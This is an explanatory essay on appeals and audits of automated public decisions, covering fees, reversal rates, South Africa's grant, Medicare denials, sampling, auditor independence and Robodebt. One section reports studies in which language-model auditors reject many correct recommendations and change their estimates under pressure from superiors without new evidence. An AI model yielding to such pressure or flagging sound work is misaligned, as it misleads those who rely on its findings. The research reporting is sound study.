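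Claimants also have to be able to pay the fee. Someone with $40 in the bank can't afford $100, however good her case, and she can't buy food with an expected $900 that may arrive in four months. Cohen and colleagues list charging only the people who lose as one option. A $100 fee would then cost a wrongly denied person $10 on average and a rightly denied one $95, which is more than the $50 he expects to win. This separates the two groups without charging anyone in advance, but a claimant who underestimates her chances will see mainly the risk of another debt. The fee may also be unlawful. Under the GDPR, for example, organisations must normally handle a request for human intervention free of charge.

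Finally, claimants need to know why the agency refused them. A claimant who isn't told why can't tell whether she is among the 10 percent of denied claimants whom the agency refused by mistake. Her chance of winning an appeal is 13.5 percent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), so an appeal is worth $135 to her and to every other claimant refused without reasons. They should all appeal if it costs $100, and none of them should if it costs $150.

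Suppose a notice tells a claimant that a named employer reported paying her $500 a week for July. She can then judge whether her case is strong or weak, because she knows whether she worked there that month. Michigan's fraud notices made this kind of judgment impossible. A specific notice costs almost nothing once the agency has written the template, so it is probably the best value of any improvement to an appeal process.

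### Huq's objection

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that individual appeals favour people with money and education. He discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its final exams in 2020 and estimated the grades of 175,000 students from coursework and data about their schools. Students could not appeal the predictive part of the grade. Huq doubts that appeals would have made the results fairer, because wealthier families would have used them more and nobody would have appealed a grade that was too high.

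The invented agency's figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose that half of the 2,000 wrongly denied people are well placed to appeal and 35 percent of them do, while only 5 percent of the other half do. That makes 400 appeals. Officers correct 315 errors in the better-placed group and 45 in the other. Both groups started with 1,000 errors, but after the appeals 685 remain in the better-placed group and 955 in the other.

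Huq also warns that appeals can add errors, for instance when parents persuade a reviewer to raise a low grade that their child deserved. With the success rates above, appeals add more errors than they remove if more than 18 rightly denied people appeal for every wrongly denied one. In the invented agency the ratio is four to one, and officers correct 360 wrongful denials and overturn 80 correct ones. But if a better model were wrong in only 2 percent of its denials and everyone appealed, the ratio would be 49 to one. The risk Huq describes therefore grows as models improve, although a wrongful denial may do so much harm that correcting one justifies several wrongful grants.

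Free help is one way to address unequal access to appeals. Cohen and colleagues suggest "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, and a payment to people who win. If an adviser raised the appeal rate in the worse-placed group from 5 to 20 percent, officers would correct another 135 errors. They would need 300 more hours for those appeals, plus time for the weak cases that the adviser failed to discourage.

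An automatic appeal goes further, because claimants no longer have to understand the notice or write anything. If every denial went to an appeal officer, the work would take 40,000 hours, as much as holding a hearing before every denial. Officers would also lose useful information, because a claimant who hasn't asked for the appeal hasn't told anyone which record is wrong, so the officer would have to ring her. The agency could limit automatic appeals to the people least likely to appeal on their own, such as claimants who never opened the notice.

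Continuing payments during the appeal helps people who depend on them, and the Supreme Court required it for welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. But it also gives people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal. If $400 of the $1,000 falls due before the decision and people who lose may keep it, a rightly denied person expects $430 from appealing instead of $50. The agency can demand the money back from people who lose, but then some claimants with good cases will refuse the payments for fear of debt. Quick decisions reduce the problem because less money is paid out in the meantime. First-time applicants have no payments to continue, so the agency would have to pay them a provisional benefit.

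These measures make appeals fairer among people who suspect a mistake. They do little for people who believe a wrong decision is correct, and Huq would rather protect them through mandatory audits of the whole system.

### What the officer decides, and with whom

An American appeal court decides questions of law afresh but usually accepts the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. Cohen and colleagues recommend reviewing models' decisions the same way. If a model is better than people at deciding whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention, the reviewer should overrule it only for a clear error. If the question is whether the model is unfair, the reviewer should decide it afresh. Their example of an unfair model is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients'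 care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients, so the algorithm recommended less care for them.

By this reasoning, a benefits officer can trust the model's arithmetic, but she should give no weight to its conclusion when a claimant disputes the records behind it. The model's data did not include the payslip that the claimant brings to the appeal. Earlier experiments suggest that an officer who is free to decide afresh may still lean towards the model's answer.

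The choice between central and local panels depends on how much the cases have in common. The United States sends patent appeals to one specialised court, whose judges get to know the subject. A central team that heard every appeal about one model could learn how it tends to behave and build precedents. A local panel, however, may know that a factory closed in March even if the wage records don't show it. Cohen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which local panels follow a common procedure and report their results. The invented agency has only one model, so it could decide appeals centrally and ask local staff to collect the evidence.

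Officers can also hear similar cases together. The fault in the hospital algorithm showed up only across thousands of patients' files. If 30 claimants appeal because the agency averaged their wages, ten officers might each see three cases and treat them as isolated mistakes. One officer with all 30 would probably notice the averaging rule. She would still have to check each person's circumstances, since some may be ineligible for another reason.

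### The South African relief grant

An appeal doesn't help claimants if they are not allowed to bring new evidence. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with little or no income. About 8 million people receive it, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The social security agency automatically checks each application against government databases and the applicant's bank account. Income above R624 a month disqualifies the applicant.

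In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) found serious faults in both checks. The databases were out of date and still listed people who had, for example, stopped receiving student aid long before. The bank check counted every deposit as income, even money the applicant was holding for someone else. The two organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the grant system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

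The appeal rules made these errors almost impossible to correct. Under regulation 6(c), a person who appealed "may not submit any evidence or information" that she had not given the agency when she applied. The application form accepted only answers to its questions, so someone whose account showed a loan from her sister could not explain it. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that people could appeal only online, although many had no smartphone or internet access.

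The National Treasury defended the automated checks partly by arguing that appeals would catch the mistakes, and said the government could let appeals consider more information. The government's lawyers conceded that the existing rules did not allow this. In January 2025 Judge Twala declared the checks unconstitutional and said that an appeal should be a complete rehearing with new evidence, so he deleted the word "not" from "may not submit". He also doubted that a wider appeal would be enough on its own, because applicants would wait too long for it.

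The government appealed, so the orders have not yet changed the grant, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had still not ruled three months later, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the delay was holding up a wider policy on income support.

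*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the state's lawyer said at the hearing that unsuccessful applicants learn the reason and can correct their details in the relevant database. The tribunal then checks the databases again. This could help a former student if the student-aid office updates its list promptly. But it makes people who are short of food responsible for correcting the government's records, a duty that Twala had called absurd. It also doesn't help the woman with the loan, because her bank record is accurate and the agency has misread it.

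The lawyer for the two organisations told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that the tribunal refuses 99 percent of them. These are an advocate's figures, and the number of people appealing is probably much smaller because, according to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, applicants must appeal separately for every month the agency refuses. The refusal rate could mean that most of the appeals are weak, or that the tribunal consults the same faulty records as the agency and gets the same answers. If everyone has a 1 percent chance of winning, whether or not the refusal was wrong, no fee or other burden on appealing can separate good cases from bad ones.

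### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms appeal when a platform removes their post or suspends their account. The platform must tell the user why it acted. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Small companies are largely exempt.

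She can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body may charge her at most a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if it loses, and if it wins it can't recover its costs from her unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The law thus relies on a penalty for frivolous appeals, another of the methods that Cohen and colleagues mention, rather than a fee to discourage weak ones. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

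The dispute bodies can't impose a binding decision, so if a platform refuses to restore a post, the user has to go to court. Their funding also gives them an incentive to side with users. The user chooses the body and the platform pays most of the cost, so a body known for ruling against platforms should attract more business. Regulators can withdraw a body's certificate, but they would have to determine whether it often rules against platforms because it is biased or because the platforms made bad decisions.

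According to the European Commission, the dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. As with the reversal figures in *Mathews*, this rate doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong.

### What reversal rates measure

The same problem affects the best-known figures on appeals, which come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Insurers in the programme denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorization in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients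 or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

That comes to about 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all the unchallenged denials were right, to 98 percent, if they were all wrong. We can't narrow this range with the appeal data alone.

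Studies of the denials themselves point to the lower end. The federal investigators' figure was 13 percent, and WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026) cites research on one large insurer that attributed roughly 15 percent of denials to rules stricter than traditional Medicare's. Neither figure covers 2024. A reversal doesn't always show that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it on appeal.

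KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers refused at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests in 2025 in each of three markets: Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and the federal insurance marketplace. A Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026), found that patients won about half of their appeals overall and nine in ten in some plans. Many patients don't know they can appeal.

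A plan that loses nine in ten appeals may be no worse than one that loses half. In all three versions of the invented agency in the table, the model wrongly denies the same 2,000 people, and officers reverse 90 percent of the wrong denials they review and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| Who appeals | Wrongly denied | Rightly denied | Errors corrected | Correct denials overturned | Reversal rate |
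|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with unusually clear cases | 200 | 40 | 180 | 2 | 76% |
| The usual mix | 400 | 1,600 | 360 | 80 | 22% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 18,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 13.5% |

The model is wrong in 10 percent of its denials throughout, but none of the reversal rates is 10 percent. The reversal rate is highest where appeals correct the fewest errors. An agency could therefore raise its reversal rate by making it harder to appeal, or lower it by offering free help, without changing any first decisions.

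Reversal rates are still useful for some comparisons. If seasonal workers' appeals suddenly succeed twice as often, and the number and kind of appeals haven't changed, something has probably gone wrong with the model or the records. The agency should publish the number of appeals and the reasons for the reversals alongside the rate, so others can make the same check.

### Appeals written with AI

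Software that drafts appeals could change who appeals. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher in Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer, needed a liver transplant that her insurer refused several times to cover. She won approval with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters, and received the new liver in May 2026. Her specialists at a leading cancer hospital had supported the transplant, so it's hard to know how much the letter contributed. But she and her husband had thought there was nothing else they could do, and a tool that gets people in that position to try again addresses one of the main weaknesses of appeals, which is that people give up.

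In Shavell's model, software that helps people write appeals lowers the cost of appealing for everyone. If a rightly denied person has a 5% chance of winning a $2,000 benefit, an appeal is worth $100 to him on average. He won't appeal if writing it takes $150 worth of effort, but he will if the software cuts that to $30. A wrongly denied person who was put off by the form now appeals too, so the agency corrects more errors but also receives more weak cases.

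Suppose appeals became so easy to draft that half of all denied claimants appealed. The invented agency would receive 10,000 appeals instead of 2,000. Officers would correct 900 errors instead of 360, but they would need 20,000 hours instead of 4,000 and would overturn 450 correct denials. Reviewers who read every denial before it took effect would correct 1,600 errors in only 10,000 hours. Leaving human review to the appeal stage saves staff time only as long as appealing is difficult enough to deter most denied claimants.

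Polished letters could also win over officers who judge a case by how well it is argued. If officers began to reverse 15 percent of correct denials instead of 5 percent, a weak appeal would be worth $300 and even more people would try one. A shorter form would help if it listed the records behind the denial, asked the claimant which one is wrong and requested a document that shows the error. Software can't answer that question better than the claimant can, but it can forge documents such as payslips, so officers would have to confirm some of them with employers.

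The agency could safely let a model grant appeals when a confirmed document settles the matter, which would leave officers more time for the rest. A person should make every decision to refuse an appeal, so that a claimant who challenges an automated denial doesn't receive another one.

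## Auditing the decisions that nobody appeals

The invented agency's model denies 20,000 people. Of these, 18,000 don't appeal, including 1,600 who were entitled to the benefit. Some never read the notice, and others assume the agency is right. Huq had these people in mind when he preferred audits to appeals, because an auditor can choose which files to examine without waiting for a complaint.

### Selective labels

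An agency usually learns whether a decision was right only if somebody checks it. The checked cases are not a random sample, so an error rate calculated from them can be badly wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the known right answer to a case.

In the invented agency, 10 percent of all denials are wrong. The rate is 20 percent among appealed denials, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal, and 24 percent among the 5,000 denials that the model is least certain about. Among the denials that nobody appeals, it is about 9 percent. The agency can't work out the overall rate from its appeals or its review queue.

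Waiting for more appeals doesn't help. After ten years the agency would have 20,000 of them and could estimate the error rate very precisely, but only for decisions that people appeal. Retraining the model on those cases could also preserve its faults. If seasonal workers rarely appeal, the new training data will contain few of the model's mistakes about them, and the next version will probably repeat them.

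Engstrom and Ho describe a similar gap at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, where software flags suspicious disclosures filed by investment advisers. They knew of no serious attempt to compare the flags with investigators' own reading, particularly for disclosures that the software had not flagged. Investigators who read only the flagged disclosures can count the false alarms, but they can't tell which suspicious disclosures the software missed.

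Complaints can still show an agency where to look. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and cites a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. However, the groups that complain most differ between services. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report street problems to their city, but early complaints to the US consumer-finance regulator seemed, if anything, to come more often from minority neighbourhoods. An agency therefore can't correct its complaint figures by assuming that disadvantaged people always complain less.

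### How many files to read

A random sample avoids the problem because every denial has the same chance of selection, whether or not the claimant appealed and however confident the model was. Suppose the agency draws 1,000 of its 20,000 denials and an auditor spends half an hour on each. The work takes 500 hours and turns up about 100 wrongful denials. If p is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and n is the number of files, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

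1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With p at 0.1 and n at 1,000, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points. The agency can report that 10 percent of its denials are wrong, plus or minus 1.9 points, or between about 1,630 and 2,370 people.

| Files read | Hours | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5.9 points |
| 250 | 125 | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.9 points |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.9 points |

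Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. The total number of denials hardly affects the margin, so a national programme with two million denials could also measure its error rate just as precisely with 1,000 files.

An agency should audit a sample of its grants as well as its denials, because appeals reveal almost no wrongful grants. If an auditor reads 300 random grants and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no errors. Among 80,000 grants, a 1 percent error rate would mean 800 wrongful payments. Mixing the grants with the denials also helps the auditor judge each file independently, because she can't tell from the grouping what the agency decided.

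### Small groups

An average can hide a group that the model treats much worse than everyone else. Raji and colleagues give an example from face recognition. Until 2019, the US government's regular test of commercial systems did not measure differences between demographic groups, so for years it did not reveal that people of Asian and African American descent were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

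The invented agency's model assigns high confidence to 2,000 denials of people with irregular earnings, and 20 percent of those denials are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 of the agency's denials would include about 100 from this group. The margin of error for the group's error rate would be 7.8 points, so the agency would know only that the rate was between about 12 and 28 percent.

Stratified sampling means dividing the cases into groups and drawing a set number from each. If the auditor reads 400 files from this group and 600 from the other 18,000 denials, the margin of error for the group falls to 3.9 points, while the margin for all denials rises only from 1.9 to 2.1 points. The auditor still reads 1,000 files, but the agency learns much more about the people it is most likely to be failing.

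The agency then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all denials. This gives an overall error rate of 0.1 × 20 percent plus 0.9 × 8.9 percent, or 10 percent. The unweighted rate of 13 percent (about 133 errors in 1,000 files) would be too high because people with irregular earnings make up 40 percent of the sample but only 10 percent of all denials.

For very small groups, the agency may do better to read every file. Suppose it denies 200 people who have just left the armed forces, a fifth of them wrongly. A random sample of 1,000 denials would include about ten of these people, and the chance that none of the ten was wrongly denied is about one in nine. Reading all 200 files would take 100 hours and leave no sampling error.

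### Deciding some cases without the model

An audit of finished decisions can show that, for example, 2 percent of all claimants are wrongly denied, but it can't show whether the agency would do better without the model. To test this, Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking, in which staff decide a random share of new cases without the model and the agency compares those decisions with the ones made using it.

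Suppose the invented agency sets aside 1,000 of its 100,000 claims for staff to decide without the model. An auditor later checks these and another 1,000 that the model decided. If staff wrongly denied 4 percent of their claims and the model wrongly denied 2 percent, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so the model is probably an improvement. If staff wrongly denied only 1 percent, the model has probably made things worse, but the agency would need a larger sample to be confident. An ordinary audit would show the same 2 percent for the model in both cases.

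Random selection matters, as Engstrom and Ho show with an example from the Social Security Administration, which decides federal disability claims. Software grouped similar appeals so that staff could work through them together. The reported results of an early pilot were 7 percent higher productivity and 12.5 percent fewer errors. But branch chiefs had chosen whether to use the software, so the branches that used it might have had more energetic managers and improved anyway.

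Benchmarking can also reveal automation bias. If reviewers who see the model's recommendation nearly always agree with it, and reviewers who don't see it often disagree with the model on similar files, the recommendation is probably swaying the first group. Engstrom and Ho add that an agency can use the results to hold a contractor to a standard without seeing its code, and that staff who keep deciding cases by hand don't lose the skill. Repeating the exercise shows whether the model is getting worse as claimants and the economy change.

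The main drawback is the harm to claimants in the reserved group. In the first example above, staff would wrongly deny about 20 more of them than the model would have, so the agency should correct those errors as soon as the auditor finds them. The comparison can also make an error-checking program seem better than it is, because staff who have used it for years may look only for the errors it flags, even when it is switched off. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people who did the job before the software arrived.

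Staff who fear for their jobs may also take unusual care over the reserved cases, which would make the old way of working look better than it was. Engstrom and Ho propose having staff work in teams to make this harder. They doubt that agencies will volunteer for benchmarking, since officials gain more from advertising a successful system than from finding its faults. Congress or the president could require benchmarking, or courts could refuse to uphold decisions made with untested systems.

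### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can do little with a file that contains only the outcome. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what an organisation should record so that others can examine its decisions later. The paper starts from English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process, for example by considering the relevant facts and ignoring irrelevant ones. A court can often answer that without understanding how a model works internally, as long as it knows which facts went into the model and what the organisation did with the output.

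Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The last column of the table applies their scheme to a benefits agency.

| Stage | Records | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, the assessment of its risks, the contract with the supplier | Whether the supplier has to hand over information for an audit |
| Model building | The source of the training data, the facts the model uses, the test results and who approved them | Whether anyone tested the model on people with irregular earnings |
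| Decision-making | The inputs, output and model version for each case, what staff saw and did, the notice | Whether the wages belonged to the claimant, and whether the reviewer opened the record |
| Investigation | Earlier audits and what the agency did about them | Whether the agency already knew about the fault |

The records have to show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the manual. In the Michigan case, for example, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the times in the log cast doubt on that account.

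The contract matters because the agency may not own the information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies. The person did not get the information because the system belonged to another company and was protected as intellectual property.

Keeping everything would also be a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an auditor can miss the important entry among millions, and that detailed records about claimants could reach the police or be exposed in a data breach. They recommend recording what a particular examiner is likely to need, in a form she can understand. For the invented agency, the wage record behind each denial is worth keeping, but a recording of the reviewer's mouse movements probably isn't.

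### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Good records are of little use if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. Raji and colleagues criticise an audit of HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job interviews. HireVue commissioned the audit, controlled the publicity and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. The auditor examined the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

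Auditors in other industries often become lenient towards the companies that hire them. Raji and colleagues cite research in which car owners tended to abandon emissions-testing stations that failed their cars, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Regularly replacing the auditor might reduce leniency on repeat visits, but the evidence is mixed because a new auditor has to learn how the organisation works. Warning people about an audit can also distort its results. Patients in 205 English hospitals rated the wards cleaner while inspections were taking place.

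The strongest evidence that better arrangements work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which heavily polluting plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

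Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They placed about half of them at random in a new system, 233 plants according to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
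- Independent technicians returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

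Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. An agency that copied only the cheapest part, such as random assignment, couldn't count on the same result.

Most of the package would be easy to apply to benefit decisions. The legislature could pay for the audit from its own budget and have an outside body assign the auditor. Raji and colleagues see benefits in letting a regulator choose the auditor or paying auditors from a central fund, and they suggest a board to monitor AI auditors and set standards for them. Repeating 20 percent of the 1,000 file reviews would take another 100 hours. These repeat reviews would be simpler than those in Gujarat, where pollution could change between the two visits, because a closed benefit file stays the same.

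Two differences weaken the comparison. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, so plants had a reason to respond to honest reports. An auditor who can only write to a benefits agency might report just as honestly and change nothing. Technicians can also measure smoke with an instrument, whereas auditors have to judge whether a claimant is living with a partner, so a second auditor may disagree with the first even if both are honest.

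Access is another difficulty for outside auditors. Auditors had some way to see confidential information in every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, but researchers who study AI systems often have none. When a group at New York University collected data on how Facebook targets advertisements, the company ordered them to stop. Raji and colleagues also recommend giving auditors a precise question, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of housing law, because "Is there bias?" is too vague to settle.

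### Software that flags errors

Reading 1,000 files takes 500 hours, but a program can check all 20,000 denials overnight. The SSA has used one called Insight since 2016. Kurt Glaze, an agency lawyer turned analyst, developed it to look for mistakes in draft disability decisions. For example, it compares the limitations a judge describes with the official requirements of a job the judge says the claimant can do. If the judge finds that someone can't lift heavy objects but can do warehouse work, Insight flags the inconsistency.

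Engstrom and Ho report that early results from Insight suggested faster processing and fewer decisions sent back for correction. But the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2019) found that, apart from two internal studies and some usage statistics, the agency wasn't regularly tracking whether Insight met its goals. Some users also said its flags were inaccurate. The hearings office required decision writers to use Insight for fully favourable decisions, which is sensible because a claimant who has won everything has no reason to appeal.

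A program like this finds only the kinds of error it was built to find. Suppose a similar checker flags 3,000 of the invented agency's denials, and 900 of them are wrong. Auditors who read the flagged files find three times as many errors as they would in 3,000 random files. But 1,100 errors remain among the other 17,000 denials, and if the agency reads only the flagged files, it will have selective labels again. It should also audit a random sample of the unflagged denials. In a sample of 500, an auditor would find about 32 errors, enough to show that the checker misses many.

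### Language models as auditors

Large language models might find errors that nobody thought to program a check for, but they may not do so reliably. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 19 tasks in which an AI assistant had recommended a restaurant. The restaurant either met all of the user's requirements or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the customer reviews shown to the model always included the review that revealed the failure. The researchers also varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked its own work.

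The models caught between 99 and 100 percent of the errors, but they also rejected many correct recommendations. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the models rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations if the assistant gave no account of its work, and 60 percent if it gave a detailed one. The rate for one model, from Alibaba, rose from 58 to 98 percent, while the rates for two Anthropic models changed much less. The Alibaba model's confidence scores were about as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so they couldn't be used to filter out the false alarms.

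These rates would be a serious problem in the invented agency, where 18,000 of the 20,000 denials are correct. With a 39 percent false-alarm rate, a language model would flag about 9,000 denials, of which 22 percent would be wrong. With a 60 percent rate, it would flag 12,800, of which only 16 percent would be wrong. The flags would help auditors rather little, since 10 percent of all denials are wrong.

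Labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut the Alibaba model's false-alarm rate from 96 to 65 percent when the assistant gave its longest account. With labels and no account from the assistant, a Google model wrongly rejected only 5 percent of correct recommendations. At that rate, it would flag 900 correct denials along with nearly all of the 2,000 wrong ones, which would be very useful. But deciding whether a restaurant is cheap enough is much easier than deciding a benefit claim, and Chen and colleagues didn't test errors that the evidence doesn't reveal. If an employer has filed someone else's wages under the claimant's number, for example, a language model that reads the same file may not detect the mistake.

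An auditor also has to stand by a finding when somebody objects. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had language models play a junior member of an accounting team and estimate a figure in a client's accounts. Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, but gave no new evidence. Wang ran 9,050 trials across twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting.

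The average estimate changed significantly in nine of the twelve settings when the partner in charge of the audit objected, and in seven when a colleague did. The client's finance chief had much less influence. When he said the estimate was too high, it never moved towards the client's figure in seven settings, including all those with OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Hints about a promotion or a job made the models less likely to change their estimates.

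That pattern suits an accounting firm, where the client has the stake in the outcome. It may be less reassuring in a benefits agency that audits itself, because the manager who objects to a finding may also be the person it embarrasses. Wang didn't test a boss with such an obvious interest, so the models might resist a boss like that. Wang suggests logging every objection and instructing the models to revise a finding only when they receive new evidence, but hasn't yet tested that instruction. Meanwhile, an agency can protect itself by saving the model's first finding and requiring a document for any later change.

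### When auditors disagree

People who doubt audits can fairly ask why the auditor's opinion should count as the right answer. Judges at the Social Security Administration disagree widely. In one region in 2018, according to Engstrom and Ho, one judge granted 8 percent of the cases they decided and another granted 98 percent. Offices assign cases to their judges at random, and the differences across the country are far too large to be due to chance. The generous judge would presumably find errors in most of the strict judge's denials if asked to audit them.

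Even a good auditor's mistakes can distort the estimated error rate. Suppose an auditor recognises 90 percent of wrongful denials but also marks 5 percent of correct denials as wrong. When the true error rate is 10 percent, she will report 13.5 percent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05). When it is 2 percent, she will report 6.7 percent, and most of the denials she marks as wrong will have been correct. The sample's margin of error doesn't account for the auditor's mistakes, so reading more files won't correct the estimate.

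If the agency knows how accurate the auditor is, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05), or 10 percent. The agency can estimate both rates by adding files with known answers to her pile, as it does with sentinel cases for reviewers.

Double review helps when the agency has no such files. Two auditors decide each case separately, without seeing the agency's decision or each other's, and a third decides the cases where they disagree. If all three are as accurate as the auditor above and err independently, the reported rate falls from 13.5 to 10.4 percent. For 1,000 files, the second auditor needs another 500 hours, and the third needs about 52 hours for roughly 104 disagreements. In practice, auditors who read the same thin file will often make the same mistake, so the improvement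 will be smaller.

The agency should publish how often the two auditors agreed, but the raw figure overstates their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. In this example they agree on 90 percent of the files, but two people who each marked a random 13.5 percent of files as wrong would agree on 77 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 for random marking and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.56. When two people in Chen and colleagues' study classified the language models' reasons for rejecting correct answers, their kappa was 0.87.

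Auditors can settle some disagreements by checking a fact. If two of them differ over whether a claimant worked in July, one can phone the employer. Other disagreements arise because the law is unclear. If the auditors differ on a third of the cases about whether two people live as a couple, the agency should report those denials separately instead of counting them as the model's errors or successes, and ask whoever writes the rule to make it clearer.

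## Turning reversals and audit findings into corrections

An auditor who reads 1,000 random denials at the invented agency finds about 100 errors, and the agency can pay those 100 people immediately. But the other 1,900 people it wrongly denied still get nothing, and the same model will wrongly deny another 2,000 next year. Repairing the cause of an error, rather than just the one case, means changing the record, rule or model that produced it and finding everyone else it harmed.

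An agency can go on repairing single cases for years without touching the cause. Australia's government did this with Robodebt.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to compare the earnings welfare recipients reported with what employers had told the tax office. Staff looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious differences a year, and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before claiming that anyone owed money. In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments with as little staff involvement as it could manage, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme. The government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

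If a recipient didn't explain the difference, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in question. It then claimed back any benefit that seemed overpaid based on the average, often with a 10 percent penalty. The law based the benefit on actual earnings in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases.

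People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which held the first hearing in private and didn't publish the decision. The commission counted 431 of these decisions from 2016 to 2022 that questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt, and about 114 that accepted it (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). The commissioner found that those 114 decisions were made without considering the law that might make averaging unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

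On 8 March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the Robodebt scheme was unlawful, according to a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. Kyrou recounts that the department didn't attend, left two of the questions unanswered, and afterwards found no grounds for an appeal. It continued averaging because not every tribunal member had rejected the practice, and it didn't mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. In May 2018 staff recommended against challenging another adverse decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

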